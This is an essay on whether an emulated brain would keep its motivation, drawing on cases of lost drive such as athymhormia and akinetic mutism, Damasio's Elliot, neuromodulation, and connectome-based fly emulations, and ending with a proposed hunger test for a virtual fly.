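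*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning and loved gardening, reading and good food. Then several tiny strokes damaged his striatum on both sides. For the next seven years he did some teaching, but only as a routine. "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm," he said. At his appointments he sat motionless and silent until the neurologist asked a question, which he usually answered briefly and well. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about while he sat there, he always answered that he had been thinking about nothing.

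The professor's memory was intact and his intellect was still at a high level, but he did very badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which a person has to work out the rule for sorting a pack of cards when told only "right" or "wrong". He had not found the first rule after 50 tries. Unlike most intelligence tests, which supply the question, this one requires people to think of possible rules themselves. So a normal score on an intelligence test may overstate how well someone without drive can think, and the same could be true of an upload.

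Patients may also fail to look after themselves. Habib's first patient, a retired police officer, never asked for food, even after going more than 24 hours without it. A young woman in Corsica sat on a bench from morning until after sunset because her parents had left her there to rest. On another day they left her in the shade on a beach, and she stayed there as the sun moved. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* reports that she felt the heat but did nothing about it, and suffered second-degree burns.

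Mr. M had two large tumours, one of which pressed on his basal ganglia. He dived into his pool on a hot day, took a few strokes, stopped and sank. He knew he was drowning and that a few kicks would save him, but he didn't kick until he saw his daughter dive in after him. He had all the knowledge a planner would need. One could say he had stopped wanting to live, or that he still wanted to live but the desire no longer made him act.

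### Money that doesn't move the hand

Schmidt and colleagues tried to distinguish between these two explanations. They studied 13 people with auto-activation deficit and 13 with untreated Parkinson's disease, in which the striatum runs short of dopamine and people often become apathetic. In one task, they told the patients how hard to squeeze a handle. In another, patients could win different amounts of money, and they won more by squeezing harder. Sensors measured how well the patients' skin conducted electricity, which rises with sweating when a person is aroused.

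Both groups squeezed as instructed, and their skin responded similarly to the money. But the patients with auto-activation deficit, unlike the others, did not squeeze harder when more money was at stake. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage had disconnected the patients' movement from their feeling for the reward. Skin conductance is a crude measure because fear and surprise also raise it. The skin response suggests that the money registered with these patients, but they may not have wanted it.

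In *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013) found less sign that reward registered with their patient KD, a 41-year-old man who had had strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides of his brain. He lost his job and didn't apply for unemployment benefit. He had been keen on music, but he never set up his music system after moving house. He spent most of the day at home, waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. His intelligence was normal and he wasn't depressed.

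In one test, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green and then had to look quickly at a target. The reward for a movement t milliseconds after green was

R = 150 · e^(−t/100) pence

A movement 100 milliseconds after the light changed earned about 55 pence, and one after 300 earned about 7. People need roughly 200 milliseconds to react to a light, so anyone who wanted a large reward had to start planning the movement before the light changed. Moving too soon cost 10 pence. Healthy people often took this risk, and 42 per cent of their movements came early, compared with only 8 per cent of KD's. In a second test, healthy people looked slightly faster towards the side that paid, while KD looked equally fast towards both.

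An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, KD began to gamble by moving early. In the last hundred trials, 43 per cent of his movements were early. Practice probably doesn't explain this, because six healthy people who repeated the test without the drug hardly changed. Several weeks on another drug, which acts on dopamine receptors, made him less apathetic and more sociable. KD is only one patient, but his case suggests that a brain can have everything needed for motivation and still not produce it because too little of one chemical signal gets through.

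The same treatment did nothing for LD, a 26-year-old kitchen worker who suffered brain damage after a heroin overdose stopped his heart. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues followed him for three years (*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, 2019). At first he neither spoke nor started any activity on his own. By the third year he was choosing films, going shopping and dreaming again, and his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75 per cent since the fifteenth month. But he still had great trouble planning anything complicated. On a delayed memory test he recalled only three items without help and 14 with hints, while a healthy person recalls about 14 without help.

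LD had recovered much of his drive but not his ability to plan. The professor could still reason well but had lost most of his drive. Together the two cases are good evidence that drive and planning depend on partly separate circuits, so a copying error could damage one and spare the other.

### Awake and silent

Akinetic mutism is a more extreme condition. The patient is awake and her eyes may follow people around the room, but she hardly moves or speaks. Damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes, around the cingulate cortex, often causes it. These patients are not paralysed. *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury* notes that some swat flies or answer a ringing telephone.

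Some patients recover and can say what it was like. In 1983, the neurologist Antonio Damasio and the neuroanatomist Gary Van Hoesen described a woman whom a stroke had left hardly speaking. About a month after the stroke, she told them she had not replied to people because she had nothing to say. Her mind had been empty, she said, and nothing had mattered. Her case led Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, to suggest that free will might be located in or near the anterior cingulate cortex. In this report's terms, she had lost drive, and perhaps ends of her own, so her case is weak evidence about free choice.

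Her account gives no hint that she felt trapped, which is some comfort to anyone who worries that an idle upload would. But people may not remember such a state well. In 1941 the surgeon Hugh Cairns reported on a girl whom a brain cyst had left mute and still. She recovered when he drained it, but remembered nothing of her time in that state.

People can lose their drive without permanently losing brain tissue. *Reversible Akinetic Mutism after Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Haemorrhage* describes two patients who developed akinetic mutism after bleeding in the brain and recovered rapidly. Scans showed no lasting damage to the cingulate cortex, and the doctors suspected that swelling and pressure had temporarily stopped it from working.

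Some neurologists regard auto-activation deficit as a mild form of akinetic mutism and explain both by a general failure to activate the brain. The two overlap, since *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder* reports akinetic mutism after strokes in the globus pallidus. Habib instead thinks the brain has a distinct system for motivation. He cites a travelling salesman who lost his drive after two small strokes in the thalamus, which belongs to the same circuit as the globus pallidus. His memory and reasoning were poor at first but recovered within a year, yet he still spent his days in bed or an armchair. If his whole brain had been underactive, one would expect his drive to have improved as well.

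### Mice that starve beside food

Animal experiments can alter the brain more precisely than a stroke does. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* describes how Zhou and Palmiter deleted a gene that mice need to make dopamine. The mice seemed normal at birth but gradually moved and ate less, and they died at about three weeks. Levodopa kept them alive, and restoring dopamine in the striatum to a tenth of its normal level was enough for them to feed normally.

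These mice still prefer sugar to plain water, according to *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease*. Many researchers therefore distinguish "liking", the pleasure of eating, from "wanting", the motivation to eat, and hold that only wanting requires dopamine. On this account, the mice starve because they lack the drive to eat, even though they would enjoy the food.

Dopamine-deficient mice may starve partly from clumsy movement, not just from lost drive. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, mice that had gone three days without levodopa still went to their food about as often as normal mice and spent about as long eating, but they took in less. Such mice also have difficulty eating hard pellets. The researchers concluded that the mice had not lost their motivation to eat.

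### A determination to overcome something

Two patients at Stanford had the opposite experience. Surgeons had placed electrodes in their brains to investigate their epilepsy. *The will to persevere induced by electrical stimulation* (Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues, 2013) reports that when a current was passed through part of the cingulate cortex, both patients expected some challenge and felt determined to overcome it. Scientific American's *Will to Persevere Can Be Triggered by Electric Stimulation* reports that one of them felt a shaking in his chest and a sense of foreboding, but was also positive about whatever was coming.

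HealthDay's *Could Electrical Brain Stimulation Boost Perseverance?* adds that the effect did not occur when the researchers pretended to switch on the current, or when they stimulated places five millimetres away. So suggestion is an unlikely explanation. The neurologist William Seeley told Quanta Magazine, in *Inside the Brain's Salience Network, the Will to Press On* (2013), that the patients had "a sense of the need to act, the need to endure".

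The current produced resolve in the two people, but it gave them nothing to be resolved about, and there was nothing in the room for them to endure. It therefore supplied at most one part of a will. The only evidence is also what they said they felt. To learn whether the current increased their drive, one would have to test whether they kept at a boring puzzle for longer with it on.

### What the patients still have

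All of these patients still have some will. The professor forced himself out of bed because he thought he ought to, so he still had a sense of duty and enough drive to act on it. One of Laplane's patients felt an absolute need to count until he reached a multiple of nine, though nobody had asked him to. People with a related condition often talk about their goals and know what they want to do but can't start, according to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*.

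Their survival also depends on other people. Mr. M's wife said he would have starved without her, and KD's flatmates cooked his dinner. If every upload had the same fault, none would prompt the others to act. A flawed scan might also leave out something throughout the brain, whereas these patients mostly have small injuries in brains that worked normally for decades. These cases therefore show that intellect can outlast most of a person's drive, but not what a mind that never had any drive would be like.

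### Good reasoning and ruinous choices

Damage further forward in the brain can leave people active but with poor judgement about what to do. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, a successful businessman in his thirties until surgeons removed a brain tumour and some damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence, memory and moral reasoning. But at work he might spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date or by subject. He lost his job, went into business with a disreputable partner against his friends' advice, and went bankrupt. His marriage ended, and he remarried, but that marriage ended too.

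Elliot told his story calmly, as if it had happened to someone else, and said that subjects which used to upset him no longer did. Damasio thought this lack of emotion caused Elliot's trouble. A healthy person considering a shady business partner gets a bad feeling before listing all the arguments. Damasio called such feelings somatic markers, because he believed they start as changes in the body or in the brain's record of it. Without these feelings, all options look about equally good, and a person can go on comparing them indefinitely.

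Another of Damasio's patients spent almost half an hour weighing two dates for his next appointment, considering his other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine and put away his diary.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa published a card game in 1994 to measure this problem. A player receives $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some. Nobody tells the player how the decks differ.

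| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Someone who took cards only from A and B would lose $2,500 over the game, and someone who kept to C and D would gain $2,500. Healthy players usually tried all the decks and then moved to C and D. Patients with damage like Elliot's kept returning to A and B.

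In 1997 the group repeated the game with ten healthy people and six patients while measuring their skin conductance. The healthy players began to sweat before choosing from the bad decks, apparently before they could say what was wrong with the decks, but the patients never showed this early response. Three patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. Cohen (1999) reported on a man who kept borrowing cars after damage to the same brain region, and likewise wrote that such patients know the likely harm but are insensitive to it when they decide.

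Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged part of this in 2004. They had healthy people play the game and questioned them in much more detail about each deck. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, and their answers often showed this knowledge before their choices did. This makes it doubtful that bodily feelings guide people to the good decks before they know anything. The players might have sweated because of what they already knew.

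Maia and McClelland did not test patients, but they suggested that the patients might choose badly because they have trouble giving up a first impression. In the original order, deck B has no loss until the ninth card, so it looks like the best deck for a while. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this idea in 2005 by rearranging the cards so that the losses came early. Patients with this kind of frontal damage then played about as well as healthy people.

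That result weakens the gambling task as evidence that the patients can't value outcomes, because a person who doesn't care about losses should play badly whatever order the cards come in. Elliot's life is harder to explain by first impressions, since he had plenty of time to notice that his partner was bad. But one life story is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

### Losing drive and losing values

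The two conditions differ most clearly in how the person responds to a prompt. If a neighbour tells the professor that it's time for the board meeting, he goes. If she tells Elliot to get on with sorting his papers, he may still spend the afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date or by subject. He needs her to tell him which is better, as Damasio did with the appointment.

The laboratory results support this distinction. In the grip experiment, the patients' skin responded to the money but their grip did not. The patients in the gambling task reached for the cards readily, but their skin showed no warning response before a bad choice. *Disrupted auto activation, dysexecutive and confabulating syndrome* reports a similar distinction by Levy and Dubois, who divide apathy into three kinds, according to whether the fault lies in emotion, thinking or auto-activation.

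Patients seldom fit one kind exactly. Elliot needed prompting to get ready for work in the morning. The retired police officer seemed as satisfied eating dishes he used to dislike as eating his old favourites, so he had lost some of his preferences as well as his drive. Habib thinks that a fault in emotion causes the inactivity in auto-activation deficit. If he is right, an upload that lost its drive would probably care less about things too, and reminding it to act would solve only part of the problem.

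### Whether relatives still see the same person

KD had been exuberant and outgoing, and said his friends now found him boring, but they evidently still thought of him as KD. In 2015, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols studied how people judge whether someone is still the same person by questioning 248 relatives of people with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often changes a person's character and social behaviour, Alzheimer's disease mainly affects memory at first, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mostly affects movement. The relatives answered questions such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

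Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest change in the patient's identity, and relatives of people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis reported the least. Across the diseases, change in moral traits such as honesty, loyalty and compassion mattered most. Memory loss had no measurable effect once the researchers accounted for moral changes. A husband who has become cruel may therefore seem less like himself than one who has forgotten his wedding but is still kind.

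This suggests that an upload could lose much of its drive and still seem to its family like the person they knew, if it stayed kind and honest. But kindness is hard to see in someone who never does anything unprompted. When a retired teacher with auto-activation deficit heard that her nephew had died, she called it tragic and added, "But now, it's really not such a big deal," according to Scientific American. Her family might well have thought her morals had changed.

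The study measured relatives' perceptions, which don't settle whether the patient is the same person. A woman who says her husband is no longer the man she married still expects the hospital to let her visit him. But her perception might matter more if he were an upload, since there would be no familiar body to reassure her.

### Whether such a person still matters

Many philosophers think a being matters morally because it can feel. Peter Singer, following Jeremy Bentham, holds that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. People with auto-activation deficit clearly can. The woman on the beach felt her skin burning, and it would have been wrong to leave her there just because she didn't complain.

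David Chalmers tests this view in his book *Reality+* (2022) by imagining a more extreme version of the Vulcans, the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. His Vulcan is conscious and can see, hear and think, but it never feels pleasure or pain, happiness or distress. It may still have serious goals, such as advancing science or helping those around it. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan just to shorten one's journey to work. If so, the capacity to feel good or bad can't be the only thing that gives a being moral status, and he concludes that moral status depends on consciousness itself.

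Others would say that the Vulcan matters because of its goals. Immanuel Kant based the dignity of persons on their capacity to reason and set their own ends, and Shelly Kagan has argued that a being that has preferences and acts on them could count morally even if it felt nothing. Chalmers's example doesn't decide between these views and his own, because his Vulcan has both consciousness and goals. A Vulcan that also wanted nothing would test his view better, and many people might be less sure that killing it was monstrous.

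An upload without emotion or drive could be a Vulcan of that second sort. On Singer's view it would have no interests to protect. On a view based on agency, its rights would depend on whether a being has to pursue ends or only be able to. The professor pursued hardly any, but nobody would conclude that he had lost his rights. People also keep their rights while they are asleep and not pursuing anything.

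Whichever view is correct, deleting an idle upload also carries a practical risk, because the upload might have recovered. LD showed no drive for many months, and none of the drugs his doctors tried made a difference, but eventually he was choosing his own films.

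## Would a copied brain keep its motivation?

If a few tiny strokes can take away most of a professor's drive, that drive must have depended on something physical in the damaged areas. So one could reply to Szabo that an upload would lack a will only if the copy were incomplete. The reply holds even if motivation is as complicated as Feynman thought.

Anyone who accepts that a computer can calculate everything the brain does should accept this reply. But it leaves open what a complete copy has to include. The most detailed scans so far yield only connectomes, which are wiring maps. A connectome could show every neuron and synapse correctly and still omit much of what makes an animal look for food.

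### One circuit, several rhythms

A crab grinds its food with teeth inside its stomach. About 30 neurons control the stomach muscles, and they produce two main rhythms, a slow one that chews the food and a faster one that filters it. Researchers can keep these neurons working in a dish, along with the nerve that supplies them with neuromodulators, chemicals that change how a whole circuit responds. Blocking that nerve usually stops the chewing rhythm and slows or stops the filtering rhythm. Adding a single modulator can often restart a rhythm. Different modulators produce different versions of it, and some neurons can switch from one rhythm to the other, even though the connections among the neurons stay the same.

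In the 2013 article *From the Connectome to Brain Function*, the neurobiologists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder concluded that a wiring diagram limits what a circuit can do but doesn't determine what it does. Similarly, a map of the London Underground shows which journeys are possible, but not which trains are running today. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, modulators can affect every neuron and synapse.

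### How hunger changes a fly's response to sugar

A hungry fruit fly extends its proboscis to sugar more readily than a fed one. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2022), in *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit*, worked out where in the brain hunger has this effect. The signal travels from sugar-sensing neurons through three layers of other neurons to the motor neurons that move the proboscis. The researchers genetically altered flies so that light would activate one type of neuron in this chain, then shone it on fed and hungry flies.

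If hunger acts on a neuron or on a later part of the chain, activating that neuron should have more effect in a hungry fly than in a fed one. If hunger acts only on earlier parts, hungry and fed flies should respond alike. When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons, hungry flies extended the proboscis more often than fed ones. The same happened with two types of neuron in the next layer, called G2N-1 and Clavicle. Hunger made no difference for the other types they tested, including the motor neuron. Thirst changed the circuit differently. In hungry flies, Clavicle responded only to sugar, but it also responded to water when the researchers concentrated the flies' blood to imitate thirst.

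A simple calculation shows what a connectome leaves out here. Suppose that the proboscis extends when the motor neuron receives a signal of at least 10, and that

signal = h × w × s

where s is the strength of the taste, w is the strength of the connections and h is a factor that rises with hunger. If s = 4 and w = 2, a fed fly with h = 1 gets a signal of 8 and doesn't eat, while a hungry fly with h = 1.5 gets 12 and does. A scan of the wiring gives an estimate of w, which is the same in both flies. It doesn't give h, or the rule by which h rises as the fly uses up its last meal.

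The rule matters more than the value of h at the moment of the scan. If the rule were right, an upload that started out too hungry would recover after its next meal. Dopamine-deficient mice ate normally with a tenth of the usual dopamine in the striatum, which also suggests that the amount of a modulator needn't be exact if the neurons can respond to it.

The rule depends partly on the body, because both the gut and the brain release chemicals that signal hunger or fullness. *Serotonergic modulation of swallowing in a complete fly vagus nerve connectome*, a study of the nerve that links a fly's brain to its internal organs, adds that an animal needs to distinguish swallowing food from the empty swallowing movements that its neurons can produce by themselves. An upload with a simulated mouth but no simulated gut might therefore never feel full, which would be the opposite of the problem Szabo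 feared.

### Which level of detail includes motivation

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail at which engineers might simulate a brain. Levels four through ten each include what the previous level represents.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Mental functions, as in traditional AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions of the brain and the links between them |
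| 3. Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | The firing of each neuron and the state of its synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents, voltages and the effects of modulators |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes |
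| 8–9. Protein complexes | How proteins combine, and where in the cell they are |
| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum effects in and between molecules |

A connectome with simple firing neurons is level 4 in the roadmap. Level 5 is the first to explicitly include the effects of modulators, and level 6 adds the amounts of the chemicals. Hormones from the glands and signals from the gut would have to come from a simulated body, which the roadmap treats separately. In a 2014 working paper for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg wrote that the experts at the roadmap's workshop leaned towards detailed electrophysiology. So most of them already expected an upload to need more than a connectome.

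A model can include some modulation without simulating every ion channel, as the example does with the factor h. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore grade neuromodulation separately from how detailed the simulated neurons are. Their scale runs from no modulators, through a single one such as dopamine, to several interacting systems with feedback. A model of hunger needs feedback because eating has to reduce the hunger.

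Getting the data may be harder than running the model. Electron microscope images show synapses clearly but reveal little about a neuron's receptors and ion channels, which determine how it responds to a modulator. Expansion microscopy may help, because it swells the tissue until a light microscope can make out the synapses, and it preserves labels that identify particular proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues report that sensors for living brains can detect only a small fraction of the hundreds of known modulatory signals. They also say nobody yet knows which of these details a faithful emulation needs.

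### Mandelbaum's argument

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues that a connectome is not enough to copy a psychology, because it leaves out dopamine, serotonin, neuropeptides and hormones. Drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the connectome. Two brains with the same connectome can therefore be in very different states of mind.

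He thinks this leaves defenders of uploading with two options. They can say that the mind depends on details finer than neurons and their connections, and try to copy those too, but copying them would take far more information and a better understanding of the brain. Or they can accept that consciousness depends on the brain's particular biology, in which case a software copy would not be conscious.

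Mandelbaum also doubts that desire can exist without feeling, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Uploads without motivation, he writes, "will not do anything on their own". They might not even have beliefs, since a state is a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action. For example, a woman who believes it is raining takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry. An upload without beliefs or desires would be a giant calculator, and its owners could not reason with it or understand how it worked.

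The point about drugs is a convincing argument that a wiring diagram isn't enough. However, a copy at level 5 or 6 could include the chemicals on Mandelbaum's list while copying far less than every molecule. The extra detail would make uploading harder and probably delay it, as he says, but it is no reason to expect an upload with the right chemistry to be idle.

His point about feeling is less secure. Habib's professor still taught out of duty, which shows that people can act with very little of the feeling that usually goes with wanting something. But the professor was conscious, so his case doesn't show that an unconscious mind could be motivated.

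Neuromodulation also makes it less likely that an upload would lose its motives but keep its intellect, as Szabo imagined. Modulators affect attention and memory as well as appetite, so a copy with none of them would probably think badly too, much as the crab's stomach neurons lose their rhythms without them. A smaller error, such as the wrong dopamine receptors in the striatum, seems more likely to produce an intelligent but idle upload. Such an error might also leave an upload active but change its character. Mandelbaum asks whether a sluggish copy of a very energetic person would still be that person.

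### Simulated worms and flies

Biologists published the first connectome of C. elegans in 1986. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulations that connect a model of the worm's neurons to a virtual body and surroundings now reproduce some basic behaviours. But a simulation can crawl realistically without having changing motives. A real worm on a patch of bacteria switches between staying put to feed and roaming, often for minutes at a time. Serotonin favours staying, and a peptide called PDF favours roaming. To switch the way the worm does, a simulation would need to include both neuromodulators, but Zanichelli and colleagues say brain models still largely omit neuromodulation.

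The Berkeley model of the fly's brain shows that a connectome can predict a lot by itself. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) compared 164 of the model's predictions with real flies and found that 91 per cent were right. The exact wiring mattered. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the main motor neuron for the proboscis fired in every simulation, but after they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one simulation out of 100.

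The figure of 91 per cent makes the model look slightly better than it is. In one experiment, the researchers predicted whether activating each of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis. For 92 types it didn't, so a model that always predicted no movement would have been right 87 per cent of the time. The actual model was right 95 per cent of the time and found ten of the 14 types that did cause movement. In other experiments, 84 per cent of the predictions were right.

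This model has no hunger, because it leaves out internal states and neuromodulation. It also does nothing until somebody stimulates it. The voltage v of each neuron changes according to

dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T

where g is the input from other neurons, v₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts and T sets the speed of change. A neuron fires when v reaches −45 millivolts. If every neuron is at rest and nobody stimulates any of them, then g = 0 and v = v₀, so

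dv/dt = (0 − 0) / T = 0

and the whole brain stays silent for ever. One could call this an upload without drive, but the researchers chose the silence as a simplification. It is no evidence that a fuller copy would be idle.

The silence also causes errors. In a real fly, activating a neuron called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, but in the model it doesn't. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that helps start feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by releasing the third neuron from this inhibition. In the model the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing.

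The same simplification, treating neurons as silent at rest, could be serious in a human upload. On the standard account of the basal ganglia, part of the globus pallidus holds actions back by constant inhibition, and an action starts when the inhibition lifts. The simplified model would lack this constant inhibition, in a region where small strokes can take away a person's drive.

### What moves Eon's fly

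Eon Systems connected the Berkeley model to a virtual body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes the company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, who described behaviours "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". In Eon's technical account, the brain model has a smaller role.

The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. If the virtual fly's leg touches sugar, software activates taste neurons in the brain model. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and the software reads the activity of a few of these in the model. Some represent turning, and others represent walking forward, grooming or feeding. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each neuron would affect the body. The brain model therefore selects among a handful of behaviours, and separate controllers, trained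 to imitate real flies, produce the movements.

The Transmitter reported that Eon had used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, which differs from Eon's description. On either account, the leg movements came from training, not from the connectome. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the video would look much the same if three rules replaced the brain model: groom when dusty, feed on sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

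Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network might make the virtual body walk. That may be true of walking, but the shuffling experiment suggests that a random network would do much worse at feeding, where the signal from tasting sugar has to reach the right motor neuron. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, agreed that the fly was not a full copy and said he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an embodied model.

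Eon also says that its model largely lacks internal states and hormonal changes, and that a real fly's responses vary with things like hunger and satiety. Its virtual fly follows taste cues to a slice of banana and starts to eat, but it would presumably do the same if it had just eaten another slice.

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes how researchers trained a network with the structure of the fly's connectome to move a virtual fly's whole body. The network learnt faster and made smaller errors than the alternatives, so the wiring seems to help. But the researchers decided which movements it should learn.

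In September 2026, after the release of a connectome for a male fly's whole central nervous system, people posted videos of virtual flies playing the video games Beat Saber and Doom. Mineault (2026) found in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the demonstrations whose code he could trace lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration said the fly had learnt one track and couldn't play others.

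Better maps should make the movements more realistic. Eon's model leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn commands from the brain into steps. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, a preprint from October 2026, describes a model that includes it. However, sensorimotor behaviour is movement in response to sensation, so even an excellent model of it could lack drive. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes another 2026 map, of how the fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. Modellers will need that kind of information to connect a virtual brain to a virtual gut.

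### A fly that gets hungry

A test of drive would give an emulated fly a body that uses up energy, and then leave the fly alone. Its energy store E would change according to

dE/dt = energy absorbed from food − energy used

A simulated gut and glands would turn E into the signals that real organs send to the brain. As E fell, a fly with drive should start searching for food, even if it can't taste or smell any. It should stop eating when full and begin again some hours later. Researchers could compare its behaviour with that of real flies, which walk more when starving. This effect depends on the neuromodulator octopamine.

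A programmer could fake this result with two rules: "if E is below 20, look for food" and "if E is above 80, stop". The researchers should therefore not write such rules or train the model by rewarding it for eating. They should also repeat the test with random wiring, a control that the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley recommends for embodied models. If the randomly wired model also fed itself properly, the behaviour would not have come from the fly's brain.

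Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, argues that validating an emulation requires checking its internal activity as well as its behaviour. The hunger experiments provide one such check. In a good emulation, hunger would increase the effect of activating the sugar-sensing neurons, G2N-1 and Clavicle, but not of activating the motor neuron. This difference would arise without anyone programming it in.

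Running the test on three versions of the fly would help separate the views. The first would have only the wiring, the second would add modulators and their receptors, and the third would also add the gut and glands. If the wiring alone were enough, Mandelbaum's argument would fail for flies. If only the third version passed, a complete copy would keep its drive, as the reply to Szabo claims, but Szabo would be right that the glands matter. If all three failed, the emulation might be missing some detail, or computers might not be capable of reproducing everything the brain does. An emulated mouse would allow a further check, because removing its dopamine should make it starve beside its food.

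A pass would be evidence of drive, but it wouldn't persuade Searle that the fly wanted anything. It also wouldn't guarantee that a human upload would want to finish her novel, since that wish may depend on parts of the brain that flies don't have. She would need a separate test. Her family could leave her alone for a weekend in a simulated house, with no messages and no software to prompt her, and see whether she made breakfast and sat down to write.
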